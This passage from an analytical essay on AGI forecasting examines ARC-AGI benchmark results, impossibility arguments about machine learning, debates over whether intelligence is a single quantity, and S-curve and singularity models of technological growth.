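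By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was scoring 99.9 per cent when it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model took notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which actions should follow, in a compact shorthand it invented as it played. In a separate trial the model could also write and run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find a route, added others for combat and for the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

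This is very likely a model of a world, one the language model had to discover by acting in it. However, the games are small and deterministic, with fixed rules and goals. In an interview with Marketplace (2025), Marcus explained why he considers world models the key to AGI, and several laboratories are building systems around them. Astra's games suggest that a language model can construct its own world model when every action gets an immediate and consistent response. A company or a hospital is much larger and gives slower, vaguer feedback.

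### Reasoning about unfamiliar problems

Marcus's main technical complaint, which he has made since 1998, is that neural networks do well on problems like those in their training data and often go wrong outside that range. According to R&D World, his examples in the Royal Society lecture included systems that couldn't label the parts of an elephant, drew five hands instead of three, or produced wiring diagrams that might kill someone who followed them.

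He does not expect more data and computing power to fix this. He said that the improvement of models with size is only an observed trend, like Moore's law about the number of transistors on a chip, and that such trends run out. He attributes the problem to the design of language models, which do everything by predicting sequences, whereas the mind has many parts that work in different ways. He would prefer hybrids of several methods, and specialised systems such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules.

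Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy and abstraction, tested for this weakness more systematically. She started from a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Mitchell and her colleagues used simpler puzzles about basic ideas such as "inside" and "above", with several variations on each, because a solver relying on a shortcut instead of the idea itself should fail some of the variations. GPT-4 solved about a third of the puzzles and people solved about nine in ten, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, a 2023 paper that Carroll lists among his references.

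Models have since solved nearly all of Chollet's original set. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on it and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind. Systems that anyone can download have also improved. FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's winning system solved 91.25 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 ARC Prize competition, where entries run without internet access. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the previous year's winning score as 24.03 per cent.

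Landgrebe and Smith (2026) are unimpressed by high test scores. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they cite evidence that test material leaks into training data, that some tests contain flaws, and that developers optimise for the test rather than for the ability it is meant to measure. ARC Prize limits leaks by keeping some of its puzzles unpublished, but developers can still train models on thousands of similar puzzles.

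The change from grids to games shows how much this can matter. In October 2026 a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's grids and 5.81 per cent on the games. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 and 2.55 per cent. Help from people doesn't carry over well either. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.6, using software people had written for the purpose, scored 97.1 per cent on a known game and 0 on an unfamiliar one.

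Marcus's complaint fits those models well but the best ones much less well. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 all scored above 97 per cent on games that had defeated every leading model in March. Their developers may since have trained them on similar games, which would make the test less novel. Even so, each unpublished game has its own rules, which a model still has to work out.

A model with a high average score can also make silly mistakes, like those in Marcus's examples. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that he considered himself "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, but conceded that the company's models still struggled with some very basic tasks.

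### Learning from few examples

A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the number of words a language model is trained on. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can, at least as efficiently as they do.

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting actions. On each level, the scorers divide the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, and square the result. An AI that needs fewer actions than the person gets no extra credit. According to The Decoder, an AI that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1 per cent. A system that tries moves at random until something works therefore scores almost nothing, even if it finishes the level.

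ARC Prize expected models to remain less efficient than people, needing far more exploration even if they could solve the games. But with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline was the median player who completed the level, from a pool of about 500 members of the public with no special skill at puzzles. At the launch, The Decoder had described a stricter baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players. Astra's result therefore shows that it was more efficient than ordinary players, but not necessarily more efficient than good ones.

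Whether this closes the gap depends on whether one counts the model's earlier training. Before playing any of the games, Astra had trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Human players also bring years of experience, but not on that scale. A trained model can now learn a small new task from little experience, but training it still takes vastly more data than a person needs to learn. Where data is plentiful, this mainly makes training more expensive, but it is an obstacle in work that has left few records to train on.

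### Learning after training

Unlike a new employee, who gets better at a job over months, a language model doesn't update its weights while it works. New information lasts only as long as it stays in the context or in notes the model can read later.

GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the trouble to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The score tripled when OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next and condensed its history when that grew long. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

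ARC Prize later tested Astra with and without its earlier reasoning preserved. In the standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it has chosen to keep, Astra scored 62.7 per cent at the highest reasoning-effort setting and 17.5 per cent at the low setting. With its reasoning preserved, it scored 98.6 and 98.0 per cent respectively. Much of what had looked like poor reasoning was forgetting, which engineers could fix without retraining the model. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

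ARC-AGI-3 tests memory only within a single game. It does not measure whether a model does office work better after six weeks than on its first day. Developers can partly make up for a lack of such learning by releasing new versions, and OpenAI's GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 all appeared within eleven weeks. New versions improve general skills, but they don't teach a model how a particular firm does things unless someone trains it on that firm's records.

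### Goals of its own

Carroll thinks AI researchers badly underrate the importance of the fact that language models don't want anything. People evolved as bodies that have to keep themselves in working order, and hunger, pain, boredom and anxiety are signals that something needs to change. ChatGPT doesn't get annoyed if he opens it and types nothing, but his students would if he stood silently in front of them. He thinks programming a chatbot to sound impatient would only fake the motive. He can imagine developers evolving AIs that have bodies, compete with one another and die if they fail, but in 2023 he saw nobody doing that.

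Carroll takes AGI to mean AI with human-like tendencies as well as human-like abilities, so a system without motives of its own does not qualify. But a machine could do almost any intellectual task a person can simply because someone asked it to, and models already work for hours on one instruction. The lack of motives is therefore little reason to think such a machine will take longer to arrive, unless some of those tasks need real motives. Original research is the obvious candidate, since good scientists may find new problems partly because the existing answers bore or annoy them, although Carroll doesn't argue this.

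ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of the question, because players have to work out what counts as winning. GPT-6.2 scored 100 per cent in November, again with its reasoning preserved. But the designers had set each goal in advance, and the model only had to find it. Choosing a goal because it is worth pursuing is a different ability, close to the one Deutsch considers essential.

### A proof that machines cannot learn to be human-like

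The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors claim to have proved that machines cannot, in practice, learn to behave like a person, which would make all this progress irrelevant. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024), they accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, so they do not dispute Deutsch's view of what is possible in principle. They argue that finding the right program would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

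They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. A situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits, so *n* measures how complicated situations can be, and a behaviour is another binary string. Ingenia can draw error-free examples from a distribution D, which pairs situations with things that people do in them. Any learning method is allowed, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The result must be a program A no longer than some limit K, and it must satisfy

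Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B*ₛ*] ≥ |B*ₛ*| / |B| + ε(*n*)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B*ₛ* is the set of human-like ones in situation *s*. The fraction is the expected score from random guessing. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed power *d*. If there are two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and situations are 100 digits long, a margin of 1/*n*² requires only 50.01 per cent accuracy. Ingenia's method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success is not negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

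The proof relies on a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies binary strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. It sounds easy, but a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that it is intractable. A fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The argument then runs as follows:

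1. Suppose that some fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and run the method on them.
3. Repeat this several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best.
4. If a perfect short program exists, the best program will very probably beat guessing by a clear margin. If none exists, it cannot.
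5. The best program's score therefore reveals which case holds, so the method has solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. That contradicts Hirahara's result, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues think it astronomically unlikely that any system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind, or even like one substantial part of it, such as language or reasoning. They argue that any such system must go wrong in exponentially many situations, and that anyone who finds it very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

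The problem with step 2 is that D changes meaning, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, and the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance need not be related to people. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew in outline, but it does not show that human behaviour is one of the distributions that no fast method can learn.

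Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. The mathematics stays the same, so learning to classify those photographs should also be intractable, yet neural networks do it. The proof would apply equally to telling dark images from bright ones, which is trivial.

Data about people has structure that arbitrary data lacks. Chess players, for example, follow rules that exclude most conceivable sequences of moves. Learning methods exploit such structure through inductive biases, or built-in preferences for some patterns over others. A bias that suits the data can make an otherwise hopeless search easy. These methods would all fail on a distribution based on a cryptographic function, which scrambles its input, but van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that human behaviour contains such a distribution.

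One might reply that people can follow any algorithm, including a scrambling one, but Guerzhoy doubts that they can do so in their heads. If they use pen and paper, the intermediate steps may appear in the data and make learning easier. He does not claim to have shown that a machine can learn human behaviour. A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like" and would have to address the possibility that some inductive bias suits the problem.

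Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands. An arbitrary D makes Ingenia's job far harder than a real engineer's, although van Rooij and colleagues present their idealised conditions as making it easier. Children, by comparison, learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, helped by whatever biases evolution gave them. Even a sound version of the proof would apply only to imitation. A machine might do excellent mathematics without responding to anything as a person would, and its developers can reward it for correct proofs without sampling human behaviour.

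### Which gaps have narrowed

The clearest progress is in modelling a small, unfamiliar world and learning its rules from little experience. In July 2026, The Decoder reported a new record of 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles has improved about as much in the leading models, though not in many cheaper ones. Memory within a task has turned out to be partly an engineering problem. Carroll's and Mitchell's tests from 2023 therefore no longer give much reason to think AGI is far off.

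Language models still do not learn on the job over months, and they lack motives, although only the learning is clearly necessary for AGI. They also have not been shown to be reliable in open-ended situations. ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score on its games would not prove that a system is AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI, partly because the games are less complex than the real world.

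Landgrebe and Smith think this last gap will never close. They argue that intelligence has to work in non-ergodic environments, meaning roughly that even a very long record of the past does not reveal the odds of what comes next. They also argue that no model can capture the behaviour of systems as complex as human beings. But people have no accurate model of such environments either. They make rough guesses and correct them, and a machine would only have to do that about as well.

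Marcus predicts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he may well be right. But the case for a much longer delay now depends mainly on whether models can retain what they learn and do messy, open-ended work, and ARC-AGI-3 does not measure either ability.

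## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can grow

Remembering what one has learned and coping with messy work are different abilities, and a machine could improve at one without improving at the other. But Good's argument depends on treating intelligence as a single quantity, so that a machine with more of it can build a successor with more still. Some cognitive scientists reply that no such quantity exists, because intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, each suited to particular problems. On their view, a machine can get better at chess or translation but can't simply get more intelligent.

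### Pinker's objection

Steven Pinker argued in June 2022 that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", in an exchange posted on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). He defined intelligence as roughly the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. In his example, a basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that suits professional rules may fail under college rules. He expected better and better gadgets but no superintelligence, and wrote that someone who wants a self-driving car has no reason to care whether it would also make a good babysitter.

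Different problems do need different strategies, but one system can learn many strategies, just as one player can learn two sets of rules. Pinker, writing about GPT-3, remarked that nobody used it to answer email or write a legal brief except to show how well it could fake one. People now routinely use its successors for both, and the same models write software, prove theorems and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. General-purpose training therefore works, but this doesn't show whether the resulting skills have much in common beyond being in the same network.

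People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise that tendency with a statistic called general intelligence, or *g*. Pinker defends *g* as a measure of differences between people, so the blogger Sarah Constantin asked why it should stop making sense above the human range. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), he answers that *g* probably reflects the overall fitness of a brain, much as a pentathlon score reflects the fitness of a body. Good swimmers also tend to be good fencers and shooters, but nobody could use the total score to design a superathlete. He adds that if superintelligence means very high scores on IQ tests, it has existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

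The digit example shows that a test designed for people can mislead when a machine takes it. People who remember more digits tend to reason better, but this was not true of those programs. Researchers therefore have to measure whether abilities go together in today's AI, rather than infer it from results in people.

### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence and instead offered the example of an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He argued that these AIs would surely soon be the main intellectual force on earth.

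Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein thought in the early 1950s that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and getting that advice in seconds would not make it any wiser. Pinker also argued that speed helps little with scientific discovery, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra binary digit in a theory's description doubles the number of candidates, a searcher who works a thousand times faster can cover only theories about ten digits longer in the same time. Scientists succeed by searching the right tiny part of the space, and finding that part depends on how well they think.

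Aaronson answered that he had first assumed Einstein's talent for looking in the right place, and then sped it up. This seems right to me, because a thousandfold speed-up is nearly worthless to a blind search, but Einstein wasn't searching blindly.

Pinker's other point, that experiments take time however fast the theorist thinks, is much stronger. The need for experiments limits how quickly such minds could change the world, but it does not make the idea of them incoherent.

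In July Pinker compared "superintelligence" with "superpower". He argued that anyone can define Superman and would recognise him, but no single physiology yields flight, X-ray vision and great strength. Aaronson replied that this is a claim about what is physically possible, whereas he had understood Pinker to be saying that the concept made no sense. He also saw no reason to think human brains were near the physical limit, because the width of the birth canal, the need to move about and limited energy had constrained their evolution, and natural selection had not favoured ability in algebraic number theory.

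Aaronson made the stronger argument about the concept. But his AI Einstein has a full set of abilities only because it copies a whole person, so it is little evidence of whether a machine built in some other way would improve at everything together.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) separates speed from intelligence. He asks whether the faster of two programs that always give the same answers is more intelligent. He also imagines a society of simulated people whose computers keep getting faster. If the people and their simulated world speed up equally, the only change they notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. Outside observers see them accelerate until their affairs become impossible to follow, but neither group sees anyone become more intelligent.

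If only the thinkers are sped up, they can reflect longer on each observation, which should improve their decisions, but they also experience a longer wait for the next observation. Using the extra computing power to add more people instead might produce more inventions per year without making any individual cleverer.

Hutter concedes that the boundary is blurred, because many algorithms give better answers when they have longer to compute. GPT-6 Astra, for example, played the ARC-AGI-3 games far better in the standard harness at its highest reasoning-effort setting than at its low one, so faster hardware could have made it a much better player in the same time. But more time does not help every system this much. Hutter observes that people are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster, and it is hard to believe that a dog with a thousand years to think would discover relativity.

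### Averaging over every environment

Hutter also helped to produce the best-known attempt to define intelligence as a single number. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), he and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is close to Pinker's definition, except that Legg and Hutter take an average:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

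Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, whose rewards set the agent's goal. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. An environment that needs 10 digits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 has a weight of about one in a million. The intelligence score Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

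The choice of weights can change which agent ranks higher. With just two environments, weighted ½ and ¼, an agent that scores 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second gets 0.5 overall, and beats an agent that scores 0.5 and 0.8, which gets 0.45. If the weights are swapped, the second agent wins by 0.525 to 0.325. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. The value of K also depends on the programming language, and no program can calculate it for every environment, so nobody can work out Υ exactly for a real system.

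The definition shows that one can talk about general intelligence without circularity or magic. An agent with a higher score achieves more on average, but need not be omniscient. However, one can average scores from any set of tasks, much as a pentathlon combines results from different events, so the formula does not show that whatever improves an agent in one environment will improve it in the others.

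The scale also has an upper limit, which is awkward for anyone who expects an explosion. The top score belongs to an ideal agent called AIXI that no computer could run. Hutter compares this with games, where nobody can play noughts and crosses better than perfectly, and perfect chess exists too, although computing it is infeasible. If perfect play scores 1, a program can improve from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 and never explode. But measuring the same program by 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is its original score, gives 10, 100 and 1,000, and these scores can grow without limit. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess. He doubts that people are anywhere near the top of the general scale, though he cannot rule it out, and he notes that tiny differences in score might still decide who wins, as split seconds do in a race.

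Ord finds the same problem in chess programs' ratings. Elo ratings measure playing strength on a logarithmic scale, so each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points each decade, its rating rises linearly while its odds rise exponentially. People can therefore agree on which of two AI systems is more intelligent but disagree about whether progress is speeding up. A claim that returns to AI research are diminishing means little without a specified measure of those returns.

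### Whether AI's abilities rise together

Researchers can test whether AI systems that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) took scores on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard in July 2026 for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or the use of software tools, and the rest cover areas such as scientific knowledge and coding. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

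Zhu then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain such correlations. The largest factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation that the benchmarks share. A related method produced one component that accounted for 79.4 per cent of all the variation in scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) puts the usual figure for human mental tests at 40 to 60 per cent. On these tests, then, the abilities of AI systems are more strongly correlated than those of people.

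Some of this correlation comes from progress over time. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores would correlate even if developers had improved each skill separately. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the largest factor's share fell to 59.6 per cent. A strong common factor remained, though the size of the fall is very uncertain, with a range that includes no fall.

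David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks AI's abilities are now diversifying. On four benchmarks, the main component's share fell from 92 per cent for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent for those released from late 2024 onwards. Krakauer accepts that the later group, with only four models, is too small to confirm a second factor. Zhu's larger and more recent sample shows little sign of such a fall, although it uses different benchmarks.

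Models do differ in smaller ways. Zhu predicted scores on each of twelve work-related benchmarks from scores on the other eleven. A simple average explained 77 per cent of the variation and three factors explained 81 per cent, but the three factors lost their advantage under another family of statistical methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis whose second component, "Claudiness", represented strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

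These correlations don't explain why the scores rise and fall together. Pinker drew a comparison with cars. One with a more powerful engine often has a better sound system because the manufacturer spent more on both. AI companies similarly collect training material for many skills at once. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for causes in the records of more than 4,000 openly available models. Larger models did reliably better on the general factor. Beyond that general improvement, size brought an extra gain on a test of broad knowledge but almost none on two tests of difficult reasoning. Some kinds of training were associated with better instruction-following but worse results on a looser kind of reasoning.

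Increasing a model's size seems to improve many abilities at once, though later training can make them diverge. This is fairly good evidence against the view that AI can only progress one ability at a time, but it covers only what the benchmarks test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one dominant factor across 156 models, and took it partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. An ability that none of them measures, such as learning a job over several months, could lag far behind without weakening the factor. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with people on ten separate cognitive faculties, which would at least make such a gap visible.

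### Large models as cultural technologies

A different objection is that rising scores do not measure the intelligence of an agent. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that these systems resemble writing, print, markets and bureaucracies.

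Farrell and colleagues compare language models to market prices. A price condenses what huge numbers of buyers and sellers know, and people can act on it without understanding how the product is made or thinking that the market is a person. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of writing and lets people rearrange it. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants. Intelligent agents, by contrast, act on a changing world, revise their ideas about it and invent new goals. They hold that more data and computing power will not turn a language model into such an agent. In a later restatement, *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

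They think the technology might matter as much as print did. They also allow that AGI is possible, because human brains do what agents do and they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not.

The description fits the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict human text, better than the training developers now add afterwards. A model that practises mathematics and programming, with a computer checking its answers, learns from its own successes and failures as well as from human writing. Astra worked out the rules of unpublished games by acting in them and revising its notes, which is close to what Farrell and colleagues say distinguishes an agent. Their contrast still holds in one respect, since Astra did not invent its own goals.

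An intelligence explosion may not require an agent. The printing press sped up science without understanding it but could not design a better press, whereas language models already write much of the code for their successors. If people still have to choose the goals and judge the results, their speed will partly limit how fast the models improve. This is a reason to expect a slower takeoff, but not to rule one out.

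### Counting research labour instead

Because intelligence is so hard to measure, several recent models of an explosion leave it out. Ord describes one by Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026), which starts from AI that can already do research as well as a person. What grows is efficiency, the amount of such work that a given quantity of computing power can do:

research labour = computing power × efficiency

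If a data centre can run 100 AI researchers, a discovery that doubles efficiency lets it run 200. Those 200 make further discoveries, and so on. Ord calls this a labour explosion and says there is still no model of a true intelligence explosion. He regards the labour version as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

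Focusing on research labour avoids much of Pinker's objection, because research labour is an ordinary quantity, like horsepower, and one can count it without deciding what intelligence is. This approach also uses Hutter's distinction, since a labour explosion needs only more or faster researchers of the same quality, such as Aaronson's Einsteins.

But the objection also applies to the starting point, AI that can do "research as well as a person", because research takes several abilities: writing code, choosing experiments, noticing that a result is wrong, and knowing which ideas to drop. If AI lacks one of them, people have to supply it, and doubling the efficiency of the rest will not double the amount of research. Developers can measure efficiency by how much computing power a model needs to reach a certain benchmark score, but halving that amount for a coding test need not halve it for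 scientific judgement.

Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current kinds of AI good at everything, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Progress might level off on tasks without such a check. Similarly, he argues that even an infinite time horizon on METR's test would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

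A labour explosion could therefore produce systems that are superhuman at AI research, programming and mathematics but ordinary at running a company or negotiating a treaty. Pinker could fairly call these very good gadgets. They would still be enough for Good's loop, which needs machines that are good at designing machines, but they would not be superintelligent in the sense of outdoing people at nearly every intellectual task. Reaching superintelligence would depend on whether a vast amount of research labour could produce ways to train abilities that nobody can yet score automatically.

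## Diminishing returns and S-shaped growth

Even a vast amount of research labour achieves little if each discovery is much harder than the one before. Good's argument works only if each improvement makes the next at least as easy to achieve, and two physicists, Theodore Modis and Jonathan Huebner, have argued from the history of technology that this cannot last. Two other physicists, Didier Sornette and Geoffrey West, studied population, economies and cities and found growth heading for a singularity. There is now a similar disagreement in the economics of AI, where in one equation an intelligence explosion depends on the size of a single exponent.

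### The logistic curve

Rabbits in a fenced field multiply exponentially at first, because more rabbits have more young. As the grass runs short their growth slows, and the population settles near the number that the field can feed. The simplest equation for this S-shaped pattern is the logistic:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M)

A is the size of the population, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, k is a constant that sets how fast it grows, and M is the ceiling. While A is small compared with M, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The population adds the most rabbits per month when it reaches half of M, and then growth falls towards zero.

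Forecasters have trouble detecting a ceiling early because it hardly affects the early data. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting value. When exponential growth has multiplied the starting value by 10, logistic growth has multiplied it by 9.91, about 1 per cent less. When the exponential multiple reaches 100, the logistic multiple is 91. If the ceiling is instead a million times the starting value, the 9.91 becomes 9.9999, and hardly any measurement of a technology is precise enough to distinguish that from 10.

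An exponential trend in AI will almost certainly flatten eventually, but the flattening could come after a tenfold rise or a millionfold one. Ord points out that faster-than-exponential growth can hide a ceiling in the same way. He lists several levels at which AI might stop improving, including the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, and the skills for which training data exist. Some of these may be far below the limits of intelligence itself.

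### Modis's S-curves

Modis, a physicist who became a forecasting consultant, thinks one can estimate how much growth is left. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) responds to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a singularity around 2045 and had written that exponential trends reach a "knee", after which they shoot upwards. Modis replies that a true exponential has no knee, because where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. He still uses the word for the moment when a trend begins to have serious effects on society, and he argues that no process can have such effects before it has completed about a tenth of its growth. He gives the example of a tree seedling, which is still vulnerable to rabbits when it is below a tenth of its full height.

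Modis tested this on US oil production, the number of transistors on Intel's chips and world population, and placed the knee at between 7 and 13 per cent of the ceiling in each case. If that holds generally, a trend that has just begun to change society can grow at most another 14-fold or so. He also found that a logistic curve fitted US economic output about three times better than an exponential, on a standard measure of error, and forecast that growth would gradually slow from 2013. For transistors, he allowed for three more generations of chips, over which the number would rise less than eightfold in total and reach its ceiling by the late 2020s.

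Modis's transistor forecast has proved very inaccurate. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which is 25 doublings in 50 years. At that average pace, the count would have risen 32-fold in the ten years after Modis wrote. The comparison with his forecast is rough because he counted only Intel's microprocessors, but the gap is large.

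His rule about the first tenth is even less accurate, because a technology can matter a great deal while still at a tiny fraction of its ceiling. Computers had plainly changed banks and offices by 1990, and at that pace the chips of 2022 had about 65,000 times as many transistors as those of 1990.

Modis's own population figures show how unreliable a fitted ceiling can be. Data from 1900 to 2009 gave a ceiling below 10 billion people, while data from the year 0 to 2000 gave 1.75 trillion, around the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent. He suggests that both could be right if small S-curves follow one another inside a larger one. Kurzweil makes a similar argument about technology, in which a new method takes over when an old one reaches its limits. Modis answers that the larger curve must flatten too. He is right, but this answer gives up the useful part of his argument, which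 was an estimate of when growth would flatten.

### Huebner's count of innovations

Huebner, who worked at a US naval weapons centre, concluded that innovation had peaked long ago. In Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), Huebner says that promised advances kept arriving later than predicted and that he wondered whether there was a limit to what technology could achieve.

Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by world population. The resulting rate rose until the nineteenth century and fell throughout the twentieth. He fitted a bell-shaped curve to it, adjusted for population growth, which peaked in 1873. From this curve he calculated that by 2004 people had developed 85 per cent of the technology they will ever find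 worth developing, and that they would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038. He also found that patents granted to US residents peaked in 1916 relative to population.

A bell curve implies a finite total whatever the data, so the choice of curve largely determined the result. The result also depends on dividing by population. Huebner's list contains more innovations from the twentieth century than from the nineteenth, and only the number per person fell. That is evidence that each innovation took more people, which is a real form of diminishing returns, but technology as a whole did not slow down.

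The choice of events is also open to dispute. Reason (2005) called the list subjective, and noted that patents per head had halved by 1985 but recovered to 75 per cent of their peak by 1999. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, preferred to track capabilities such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. *A dark age of Innovation?* (Nova, 2005) reproduces his comment that some of these had grown exponentially and some had not.

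*Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) provides a later and much larger count, using language models to identify 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia, up to 1999. In Britain, innovations per head have stagnated since the Industrial Revolution, and in Germany and France they fell after the Second World War. In the United States, which has produced the most innovations since the early twentieth century, they have risen steadily for two centuries. Wikipedia's editors have their own biases, but the American trend clearly has not followed Huebner's curve.

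Huebner allowed for another reading of his data, in which people are reaching the limits of the human brain rather than of technology. He listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again. If that reading is right, his figures are a reason to expect more from AI.

### Population and the singularity of 2052

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), Anders Johansen and Sornette, physicists then at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied the world's population and economic output since the year 0, together with six stock indices, including a version of the Dow Jones that starts in 1790. They found that all of these had grown faster than exponentially, and that most of the data showed no S-curve.

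Their explanation starts from the logistic equation. More people make more inventions, and inventions such as farming and fertiliser allow the Earth to feed more people. If the ceiling rises faster than the population, it never slows growth down, and the equation becomes

dp/dt = c · p^(1+s)

where p is the population, c is a constant and s is a positive number. However small s is, p becomes infinite at a finite date.

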